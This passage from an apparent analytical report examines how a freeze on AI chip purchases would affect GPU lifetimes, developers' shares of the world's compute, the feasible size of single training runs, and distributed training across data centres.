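That test makes sense for someone deciding whether to buy a chip, but not for someone who already owns one, because the purchase price is gone whether the chip runs or not. Spreading the price of a $30,000 chip over six years gives a yearly charge of $5,000. If Brightman's loss of $4,400 includes a charge of that size, the owner would still take in about $600 more than it spent by leaving the chip on, or more if the loss also includes the cost of capital.

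Burry could therefore be right about profits even if the fleet lost no chips. The dispute bears mainly on how likely a freeze is, because the accounting schedule would not affect how long chips kept running after one. If chips earn back their cost too slowly, companies will have to write off billions of dollars and lenders may stop financing more. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged the problem in November 2025. Duffy reports her saying that the company's position depended on whether advanced chips last "three years, four years, five years or even longer".

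### When it pays to switch off a working chip

An owner who wants to make money should keep a chip running as long as

*value of its output > power, space and upkeep + net value of what a newer chip would produce with the same power*

The last term is an opportunity cost, the gain the owner gives up by not using the power for something better. It is zero if the data centre has spare power. Many data centres have none, and there the opportunity cost can be large enough to justify retiring a chip that still earns far more than it costs to run.

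Goedecke gives figures that show why an owner might replace working chips. Nvidia's B100, an early Blackwell chip, reportedly uses twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. Suppose a data centre has power for 1,000 A100s and rents them out at $1.35 an hour each, the price in December 2025. They bring in about $11.8 million a year. The same power would run 500 B100s, which do as much work as 2,500 A100s and would earn $29.6 million a year if customers paid the same price for the same work. In one year, the difference of nearly $18 million would cover a price of about $35,000 per B100. So while B100s are on sale, the owner has good reason to unplug the A100s, even though they are all profitable.

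If purchases stopped, owners couldn't buy B100s, so the last term would eventually disappear and the A100s would keep running. The term would remain at first because owners short of power might still unplug old chips to make room for new ones they had already received.

If spending stayed flat instead, newer chips would keep replacing older ones. This would never reduce total computing capacity, because owners replace chips only when they get more computing from the same power. In the example, the site's capacity rises by a factor of 2.5. The 500 new chips do the work of 2,500 A100s, and the net gain after removing the old chips is equivalent to 1,500 A100s.

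Kshirsagar's strongest argument is his prediction that running H100s in sites short of power will become "untenable at any rental price". He cites an index by Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip prices, which rates Blackwell as roughly 25 times as efficient as older chips. That is ten times the factor implied by Goedecke's figures, and it probably describes the most favourable kind of work. With either factor, this argument too depends on a steady supply of Blackwell chips.

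### What rental prices and old machines suggest

With the opportunity cost gone, an owner only has to consider whether a chip's output is worth more than its running costs. Rental prices give a rough answer. Kshirsagar cites Silicon Data figures showing that an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour in December 2025 and an A100 for $1.35. The H100 had once rented for more than $8 an hour.

Kshirsagar believes that these prices had fallen to running costs plus a small margin, but electricity is only a small part of an H100's rent. Stanford's figures for late 2025 imply about 1.7 kilowatts of site power per H100e, including cooling, which costs 17 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Space, staff and upkeep would have to cost about eleven times as much to use up the rest of the rent. Companies that rent out GPUs have other large expenses, such as interest on the loans that paid for the chips,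 but they would owe that interest even if they switched the chips off.

The gap between the two prices is also smaller than it would be if the A100 were nearly worthless. An A100 performs roughly a third as many operations as an H100, so at $1.35 its customers were paying about twice as much per operation as H100 customers. Some of them probably needed its memory more than its speed, or had software that already worked on it. The A100 came out in 2020 and still had paying customers more than five years later, during the largest expansion of supply in the industry's history.

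How a freeze affected rents would depend on what caused it. If a government banned sales while demand kept growing, every existing chip would rise in value. If customers had lost interest in AI, rents would fall and some owners would switch chips off. H100 rents would have to fall by about another 90% before they no longer covered electricity, though owners would reach their limit somewhat sooner because they also pay for space and upkeep. Unlike broken chips, idle ones could be turned back on for any developer willing to pay the running costs, and a slump would make large amounts of computing cheap for those who still wanted to train.

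Old machines have stayed in use for a long time. Alpine Macro says that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that six-year-old GPUs were also fully used. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. Google, Nvidia and Amazon all profit from the belief that chips last, and none has published what share of its old chips survive.

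Microsoft's withdrawals of GPUs from Azure, its cloud service, are firmer evidence because they have specific dates, which *On GPU Depreciation* lists. Azure announced that it would retire machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 GPUs in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after those chips came out, and machines with the V100 in September 2025, about seven and a half years after its release. Individual machines served for less time, since Azure must have installed many of them well after launch. But Microsoft retired them while better chips were on sale, so their ages understate how long it would have kept them if it had stopped buying new ones.

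By contrast, the claim that GPUs last "three years at most" is poorly sourced. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor's social media post that quoted an unnamed Google engineer, apparently from a paid interview for investors. The engineer gave an opinion about heavy use but no failure data.

Chips stop being used for frontier training before they are retired. Bader told Duffy that a GPU is good for training for 18 to 24 months and for running models for about five years after that. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to its last use in training one of the ten largest models of the day. For five designs, starting with the V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Because this time is counted from the design's release, a chip bought two years later would have had about two years at the frontier, which is consistent with Bader's estimate.

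Going by that record, the H100, released in 2022, would be leaving frontier training about now. Earlier chips left because developers could buy better ones. In a freeze, developers would be limited to existing chips, so older ones could stay in training longer, though there are limits on combining different generations in one run.

### Why one constant rate misleads

Economic models usually reduce all of this to a single number. Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, set out in *GATE* (2025), tracks the world's computing stock *Q* with the equation

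*dQ/dt = additions − δQ*

where *δ* is the depreciation rate. Its default value is 0.3, so the stock loses computing power at a rate of 30% a year before new chips arrive. With no purchases, half would be gone in 2.3 years and 59% in three. Applied to the purchase stop in the table, this rate would leave about 11.5 million H100e after three years, compared with 20.5 million at 9%.

*GATE* bases its failure rate of about 0.3 on the Titan supercomputer. It assumes that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and it gives the inverse of that lifetime as about 0.3, though it is actually 0.36. This method works if GPUs fail at a constant rate and the average includes those that outlast the study. Titan's data fit neither condition well. Failures clustered around particular ages, and 15,099 of the 19,319 older GPUs had not failed when observation ended. If the 2.8 years is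 an average over only the GPUs that failed, it is little help in estimating how many would fail. At a constant 30% a year, only one GPU in six would reach its sixth year, but most of those in Titan's bottom section did, even in the warmest positions.

*GATE* also describes the 30% as covering technological obsolescence, although the number comes from failures alone. Obsolescence doesn't belong in this equation anyway, because *Q* counts operations per year, and a chip performs just as many after a better one comes out. The model already accounts for better hardware by letting each dollar buy more computing in later years, so subtracting obsolete chips as well makes sense only if owners actually scrap them. Owners do that when replacements are available, so the scrapping rate should fall towards zero as purchases do, but *GATE* keeps it the same whether the world buys 13 million H100e a year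 or none.

A constant rate also ignores age, removing the same fraction of the fleet whether most chips are under a year old or four years old. In a freeze, this probably overstates losses in the first two years and could understate them later.

The depreciation rate matters little during the rapid growth that *GATE* was built to study. If a stock of 100 units triples in a year, losing 30 of the original units rather than 5 makes little difference, because at least 200 new ones have arrived. In a freeze, the rate largely determines how fast the fleet shrinks. Keeping the fleet at the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would take about 6 million new H100e a year at *GATE*'s rate, nearly half of what the world bought in 2025. At failure rates of 3% to 9%, it would take 0.6 to 1.8 million.

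## How large a share of the fleet one training run could take

Most of the installed chips would survive a freeze of several years, but each developer has the use of only a small part of them. The room for a larger run therefore depends on how much of the fleet one company controls and how much of that it will tie up in a single model:

*run share = developer's share of the fleet × run's share of the developer's capacity*

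The largest training run with a public estimate would have taken 90 days on about 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025. One company could probably raise that share to 5% on its own. Reaching 10% would require either fewer competitors or a large chip owner willing to turn away paying customers.

### What the leading developers use

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a smaller share a year earlier. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a figure for the computing power each developer used for research, training and serving customers. The last column shows each figure as a share of the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the time.

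| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the running fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

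The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the fleet. Smaller developers of language models and companies that run freely downloadable models use part of the rest. Much of it goes to systems that have little to do with chatbots, such as those that choose advertisements, generate video or help biologists.

OpenAI's figure is among the firmest because it starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of power the company disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips using the power draw of Nvidia's servers and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion, by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building loads. If it does, OpenAI had just over a million H100e, or about 7% of the fleet.

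The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, and scaling OpenAI's chips by that ratio gives 0.73 million H100e, well below the published estimate. This method could understate Anthropic's capacity, because Anthropic may have added most of it late in the year and rents many of Amazon's Trainium chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's.

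It is hard to separate the chips used by Google's and Meta's AI laboratories from those used by the rest of each company. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, a fifth of the world's total. Its finance chief said about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies but also serves Google's own models to business customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind could use 46% of Google's running chips, with an interval of 32% to 67%. It assumes Meta's laboratory could use about half of Meta's, because the company says its core business, including the systems that pick posts and advertisements, still takes a large part of its investment.

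No estimates of this kind exist for 2026 yet, but the two largest independent developers have clearly kept growing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their computing power that year. If they do, and the running fleet grows by a factor of 2.6 to 3, OpenAI's share will rise from 11% to about 15–17%, and Anthropic's from 7% to about 10–11%.

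Growth of this kind cannot continue for long even without a freeze. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They could do this by getting a large part of each year's new chips, without taking chips that other users already have. If purchases stopped, that would be possible only until the last orders arrived. After that, any computing power one developer gained would have to come from another user.

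### How much of a developer's capacity goes into one run

Developers use most of their chips for work other than the final training runs of finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and basic research.

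The estimate combines press reports of OpenAI's spending with calculations of what each model cost to train. It covers models that OpenAI published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and counts only the run that produced the released version. Epoch AI counts rehearsals, which developers call derisking runs, as research, along with the training of any model that OpenAI abandoned or had not yet released. The $500 million could therefore be well below what OpenAI spent on all large runs.

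OpenAI's final training runs took about $500 million, or 7%, of its 2024 computing bill, which was reportedly $6.8 billion. A single run can use a much larger share of capacity while it lasts. If the whole $500 million had gone into one three-month run, that run would have used 29% of the company's average capacity during those months.

In 2025 OpenAI moved more of its chips to serving customers. Research and development fell from roughly three-quarters of its computing budget in 2024 to about half in 2025, although spending on it rose from $5 billion to $8 billion or $9 billion. OpenAI had enough chips for a larger final training run, but Epoch AI estimates that its flagship model, GPT-5, took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 had. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI had not yet learned how to make good use of much more post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from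 text practises particular skills, and that competition left little time to find out.

Meta also used only a small part of its hardware for its biggest disclosed run. By the end of 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but it trained Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, on 32,000 GPUs. That was less than 5% of the roughly 700,000 H100e it owned.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* divides OpenAI's 2024 capacity very differently, giving 40% to training runs and only 4% to research experiments. The forecast counts attempts that never led to a product as training runs, but this difference in categories can't explain the whole gap on experiments. AI 2027 describes its breakdown as a best guess, while Epoch AI started from reported spending. Epoch AI's low figure for final runs therefore deserves more weight, though it covers only one company in one year.

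### The largest known run compared with the fleet

In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. A run the size of Grok 4 would therefore have taken about 1% of the fleet, or about 160,000 H100e, for those 90 days.

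However, the dates do not match, because xAI trained Grok 4 in the first half of 2025 or earlier, when the fleet was much smaller. Cumulative sales reached about 6.7 million H100e by the end of 2024 and 12.6 million by mid-2025, so perhaps 7 to 9 million were running in the spring of 2025. If the run lasted 90 days, it used about 2% of the chips that existed at the time.

xAI managed this with a small share of the world's chips because it gave so much of its capacity to one model. In February 2025 it had about 200,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the use of perhaps 34,000 H100e elsewhere. On the same assumptions, Grok 4 took more than two-thirds of that. OpenAI had far more chips but apparently never put as many into one run, so a developer's size alone is a poor guide to the size of its largest model.

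The estimate for Grok 4 is rough because it relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. If the true figure were twice as high, the share would also double. Other companies disclose even less. Epoch AI marks its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as speculative because it had to guess from the likely size of earlier Claude models.

The closed models of 2026 have no comparable estimates, and some of them are probably larger than Grok 4. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, when 20 to 26 million H100e were running. That run would take 3% to 4% of the fleet for 90 days, or half that share for 180 days. Nobody outside the companies knows whether one that large has taken place. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's public question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence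 model* (2025), which stays open until June 2027, forecasters are still estimating the chance of a run of even 10^27 FLOP.

The present share could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 4%. If one run could take 5% of the fleet, training runs could grow fivefold from a share of 1%, but only by a quarter from a share of 4%. In the second case, developers would already have used most of the room for growth to train larger models.

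### How high the share could go

The highest published range, 10% to 40%, comes from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of whether scaling could continue to 2030. Epoch assumed that a single laboratory might own that share of the world's data-centre GPUs, partly because Meta had reportedly bought a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies in 2023. The range describes ownership by one developer, though it is sometimes mistaken for the share of one training run. It now looks high even as an estimate of what a developer can use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, well inside the range, but DeepMind could use only about a tenth.

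The same analysis assumed that a laboratory would use about 80% of its chips for training, on the grounds that developers should use similar amounts of computation to train a model and to serve it. If the next model takes four times as much computation to train as the current one, a developer training the next model while serving the current one needs four-fifths of its chips for training. This argument gives a lower share during a freeze, falling to half if the next model is no larger than the current one.

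OpenAI was already close to that half in 2025, when it split its capacity evenly between research and service even though its fleet was growing fast. Half of its capacity would be about 870,000 H100e, enough for a 90-day run of 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than five times as large as Grok 4's. That run would use 5% of the end-2025 fleet and take no chips from customer service, but it would stop all of OpenAI's other research during the run.

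The AI 2027 forecast also reaches about 5%. It projects that the leading company's share of the world's computing power will rise from 6% in early 2025 to 18% in late 2027, while the part of that capacity it uses for training runs falls from 40% to 20%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4% of the world's computing power for the first model in the scenario, 5% for the one trained from April 2026 to March 2027, and less than 4% by the end. The share falls again because AI systems in the scenario do more and more of the research and need chips for their experiments.

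So far, the forecast has been more accurate about the leading company's share of computing power than about the size of its training runs. It put the leader's share at 9% of the world's total for the second half of 2025 and early 2026, close to the current estimate for OpenAI. But it also predicted that a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would finish by February 2026, eight times the largest run with a public estimate. Either a developer completed such a run without revealing its size, or the leader put much less than 40% of its chips into one model.

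*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) covers a longer period and gives the fraction of each year's training computation that went into the largest model. GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020, Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022 and OpenAI's GPT-4o for about 10% in 2024. The decline was not steady, since the paper's totals for 2023 imply 37% for Google's Gemini Ultra. For later years the paper uses a range of 5% to 50%. At most two developers could train a model of the largest size if the share were 50%, and at most twenty if it were 5%.

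These fractions are much larger than run share because the total includes only the training of notable released models. It leaves out experiments, service to customers and every model missing from the database. Converting them requires an estimate of how much of the world's computing goes into training released models. Kumar and Manning assume 40% for 2025 and 2026, following AI 2027. The largest model would then take between 2% and 20% of what the world's chips could do in a year. The top of that range is impossible for a short run, because doing 20% of a year's work in 90 days would need about 80% of the fleet. If we instead use the 7% that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, the largest model would occupy between 1% and 14% of the fleet for 90 days, which fits the other evidence much better.

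One training run could take a larger share of the fleet if a freeze drove some developers out and the others took over their chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI progress disappoints and investment levels off after companies finish the clusters they have started. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level, and about three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. If two companies took over the capacity of today's five, each would hold 19% of the fleet.

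The table compares these cases using the end-2025 fleet, 90 days of training and 40% utilisation.

| Case | Developer's share of the fleet | Run's share of the developer's capacity | Run share | Size of run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run the size of Grok 4 at SpaceXAI | 4% | 26% | 1% | 5 × 10^26 |
| OpenAI puts all its research capacity into one run | 11% | 50% | 5% | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| AI 2027's shares for a run in 2026 | 14% | 36% | 5% | 2.5 × 10^27 |
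| Two developers divide the capacity of five | 19% | 50% | 10% | 4.8 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions, low end | 10% | 80% | 8% | 4 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions, high end | 40% | 80% | 32% | 1.6 × 10^28 |

The run in the last row would require one developer to control more chips than the five largest developers together used at the end of 2025. A government could perhaps arrange this by merging its national companies' efforts, but a commercial developer has no obvious way to do it. All of the larger runs would also require getting that many chips to work on one model at once, a separate engineering problem.

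### Why owners and customers would resist

Five companies, including Google and Meta, own 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, so either would have to persuade an owner before it could increase its share.

Google and Meta could enlarge their AI labs' shares of the fleet by reassigning chips they already run. If Google gave DeepMind all of its running chips, DeepMind's share of the world's fleet would double from a tenth to a fifth, and half of that would be enough for a training run on 10% of the fleet. But Google would have to cut off its cloud customers, including Anthropic, and take chips away from its search and advertising systems. Meta has a similar choice. Its advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, and the company credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise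 in the time people spend watching videos on Instagram. Meta would have to expect a great deal from a larger language model to justify giving that up, even for three months.

Within AI developers, serving customers also competes with training for chips. Half of OpenAI's chips serve around a billion users, and the revenue helps to pay for the other half. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it needed chips to serve those customers. A newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than global capacity to produce them. If chip purchases stopped while demand kept rising, developers would lose more sales each month for every chip they moved to training.

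A developer that could not add chips could ease this conflict by raising prices. It would lose the customers who valued the service least, which would free some capacity without reducing revenue in proportion. Some of the chips that serve its models would still be unavailable, though. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that may add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's capacity, and OpenAI probably can't use those machines for research.

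Contracts slow any change in who uses which chips. Large cloud deals typically run for five years, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites. OpenAI would therefore keep most of its current chips through a freeze, as long as it could pay for them, but its competitors would keep most of theirs too. Meta's agreement with CoreWeave, for example, runs until the end of 2031. Epoch AI notes that long-term contracts already cover much of the capacity that the leading labs do not use, and that expanding into it may be difficult and expensive.

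Chips still on order at the start of a freeze would be easier to redirect, because no one would depend on them yet. If purchases had stopped at the end of 2025, about 10.7 million H100e would have been awaiting delivery or installation. A developer in OpenAI's position that secured a quarter of them would have raised its share of the fleet from 11% to about 17% within a year. But many of those chips already had customers waiting for them, so a developer that wanted more than it had contracted for would have had to outbid someone.

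### How Colossus 1 changed hands

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a large block of working chips from a competitor, SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. For $1.25 billion a month, it gets all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs (about 280,000 H100e), and part of the newer Colossus 2. xAI had almost certainly trained Grok 4 on Colossus 1, and transferring that capacity to Anthropic required no new chips.

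SpaceX has since agreed to rent chips to other companies. According to Epoch AI, Google will rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs, probably Blackwells equivalent to 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, has a deal worth $150 million a month. The Google deal and Colossus 1 together cover about 40% of the 1.4 million H100e that SpaceX had in mid-2026. Contracts and rivalry evidently do not prevent a developer from giving up chips if it is paid enough.

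Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the $1.30 to $1.60 paid by customers who signed long contracts in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's rate is harder to work out because the size of its part of Colossus 2 is not public, but it would be about $6 for Colossus 1 alone. Rents overall have risen by around 30% this year, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. When several developers compete for larger shares of a limited fleet, much of the money they spend goes to the owners as higher rents.

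Colossus 1 raised Anthropic's capacity by about a quarter over its level at the end of 2025, but the deal added little to Anthropic's share of the fleet because the site holds only 1% to 1.4% of the chips running in mid-2026. OpenAI would have needed about six sites as large as Colossus 1 to double its end-2025 share through such deals, and few sites that large exist.

SpaceX could give up Colossus 1 because it was filling Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expects to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. An owner that couldn't buy replacements would lose its own chance to train large models. Such deals would still happen in a freeze, but mainly where a developer had decided to stop competing or had run out of money.

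### Whether a crash would make large runs cheaper

If a collapse in AI investment caused the freeze, many developers might be in that position. Companies can cut research and training quickly, while data centre owners need years of income to recover what they spent. A crash could therefore leave many chips without customers and push rents down towards running costs, which would make large runs cheaper for the developers that survived.

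A 90-day run on 10% of the end-2025 fleet would use about 3.5 billion H100e-hours. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, the run would cost $15.6 billion, almost as much as OpenAI spent on computing in 2025. At $2.10, the hourly rent for an H100 in December 2025, it would cost $7.3 billion. If a crash pushed the price down to 50 cents, the run would cost $1.7 billion.

Even at 50 cents, a developer needs $1.7 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors as well as customers to pay for their growth, and the loss of confidence that made chips cheap would also make it hard for them to raise money. They would still owe rent under contracts signed at the old prices. The $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend in 2026 is more than enough for a 10% run at any of these prices, but that budget depends on the boom continuing. After a crash, the company might have to give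 up chips to stay solvent while others rented them at a discount.

A crash in share prices might not stop the large owners from spending. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, points out that the big cloud companies' other revenues do not depend much on the business cycle. He also argues that past investment has "baked in" a good deal of growth in computing power, so cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect. But he now thinks investment would be less likely to hold up than when he first made the argument, because companies now fund much more of it with debt and spend far more relative to their revenues.

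Cheap chips would therefore most help companies with other income, especially Google. It owns more AI computing power than anyone else, earns most of its money from advertising and could take back chips as its cloud customers gave them up. Using half the chips it had running at the end of 2025, it could have trained a model on 11% of the world's chips without renting any. But it would have had less reason to hurry if its competitors were cutting back, and its shareholders might have objected to a record training run during a slump.

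A government ban on chip sales would raise the rent on existing chips, probably by more than it rose in 2026. Developers with strong sales could still outbid weaker ones for one Colossus-sized cluster at a time, but a leader that wanted a much larger run quickly would have to take most of the chips for it from its own research and customers. Under those conditions, 5% of the fleet is a more realistic limit than 10%.

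## How many chips and how many months a single run can use

A run on about 5% of the end-2025 fleet, or half of OpenAI's capacity, would use 870,000 H100e, about three times as many as Colossus 1 holds. It would have to span several sites or wait for a much larger site, such as Colossus 2. Networks and software could probably support a run across several sites, although nobody has published a frontier-sized test of the methods that would make this easiest.

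A developer can also do more computation on the same chips by training for longer. A simple economic argument puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months while chips and algorithms keep improving, and about eleven months if developers can't buy better chips.

### How chips share a training step

Data parallelism is the simplest way to share a training step among many groups of chips. Each group holds a complete copy of the model. The software splits a batch of training data, usually millions of tokens, among the groups. Each group runs its part through the model and computes a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the error on that data. The groups then exchange gradients, average them and apply the result, so all the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until this exchange is finished, so the slowest group or connection holds up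 all the others.

Frontier models don't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers also divide each copy among many chips, which can hold different layers or pieces of the same layer. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) notes that chips sharing a layer must communicate several times per layer, while data parallelism needs only one exchange of gradients per step. A developer can therefore keep each copy of the model at one site and send only gradients between sites.

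### Distance, bandwidth and batch size

The distance between data centres is, by itself, only a minor obstacle to training a model across them. In its 2024 analysis of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI imagined the major US data centres joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and an exchange of gradients needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. At that pace, a 300-day run could make 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would allow about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, more than 100,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

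Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, is a tighter limit. Epoch AI considered a model with 16 trillion parameters and a network switch that handles 51.2 terabits a second. Sending the gradients as 8-bit numbers would take about five seconds per step, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. In 90 days, the same connection would support about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times what the OpenAI-sized run would need.

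That result relies heavily on the 60-million-token batch, a size that Epoch AI took from speculation about GPT-4. With larger batches, a run needs fewer exchanges for the same amount of data, but the benefit fades. Averaging over more data makes the gradient less noisy, and at some point it is already accurate enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research:

*gain per step = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)*

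The noise scale depends on the model and grows as training proceeds. When the batch equals the noise scale, a step achieves half the largest possible gain. Doubling the batch raises the fraction to two-thirds, so twice the data and computation produce only a third more progress.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a typical batch of 4 million tokens. Epoch AI calculates that this batch size would cut the 90-day limit for one switch to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run. Eight switches would raise the limit to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and 32 would raise it to about 8 × 10^27. Epoch AI thought 8 to 32 switches between each pair of data centres were achievable, given what Google had already built. The OpenAI-sized run, at 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, would just fit within the limit for eight switches, even with small batches and very distant sites. Developers could also keep buying switches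 and fibre during a freeze.

### Limits inside a cluster

Chips can also wait for data within a single site. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s to find the size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what one GPU can sustain alone. This happened at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for ordinary models and about 7 × 10^28 FLOP for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

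The limit exists because a larger run in the same three months needs more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every calculation. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. It therefore has to multiply blocks of numbers roughly 900 wide and 900 high to run at full speed. With smaller blocks, it is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips. Adding chips beyond this point still speeds up the run, but each one helps less. A three-month run could not grow past around 10^31 FLOP, however many chips it used, because every operation takes at least a few microseconds.

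The OpenAI-sized run is about a seventh of the lower threshold. Even a run on a third of the end-2025 fleet would use 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, just under that threshold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, and they assume that chips never fail. But a spending freeze would keep runs from growing far into the range where these limits matter.

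In this model, the threshold rises with the square of the training time, so extending a run from three months to six would raise it from 2 × 10^28 to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Doubling the time allows an AI model with twice as many parameters, which can be split efficiently across twice as many chips, and each chip also runs for twice as long.

### Training at several sites

Developers have already trained large models on more than one cluster. Google reportedly used several data centres for Gemini Ultra, and Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among later examples. Separate clusters can be close together, and it is unclear how far apart the Gemini Ultra sites were, so these examples don't show that training across long distances is easy.

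Newer sites are designed to train models together over longer distances. Lockwood (2026), who helped design training clusters at Microsoft, reports in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that the company's Fairwater design puts hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network at a 450-megawatt site, and that Microsoft intends to train models across several such sites in different regions. Power is one reason to spread runs out. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that on past trends the leading AI site would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, and they expect developers to distribute runs across sites to avoid needing that much power in one place. During a freeze, developers would have another reason, since most of the chips they could add to a run would be in other buildings.

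Training software can also exchange updates less often. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then compare how far their parameters have moved:

*shared update = average over groups of (parameters at the last exchange − current parameters)*

The software treats this average as a gradient and applies it with momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. If the groups exchange updates every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth as much data as they would by exchanging them every step.

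In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), DiLoCo reached a lower error than ordinary data parallelism on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, even though its copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. It also used less than a hundredth of the communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of such methods, reports that they work better as models grow and that they tolerate groups of chips dropping out and rejoining.

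In the newest version, groups of chips do not have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step while the chips keep training. A central program combines the updates from whichever groups are ready. In a test with a 5-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, the model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 after conventional training, and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 58.7. The two methods also performed about equally with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

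Google DeepMind (2026) has used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. A 16-trillion-parameter model is about 1,300 times as large, so it would need 3 to 7 terabits a second if the required bandwidth grew in proportion to model size. That is well within the capacity of the single switch Epoch AI imagines, which is at least 10,000 times as fast as the connections Google DeepMind used.

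The main weakness of this evidence is that the models are small. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 17,000 times less than Grok 4 took. Results have improved with scale so far, but a developer would take a large risk by first trying the method on its most expensive run. It could fall back on conventional training with faster connections, which companies have already used for frontier models.

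### Failures and borrowed chips

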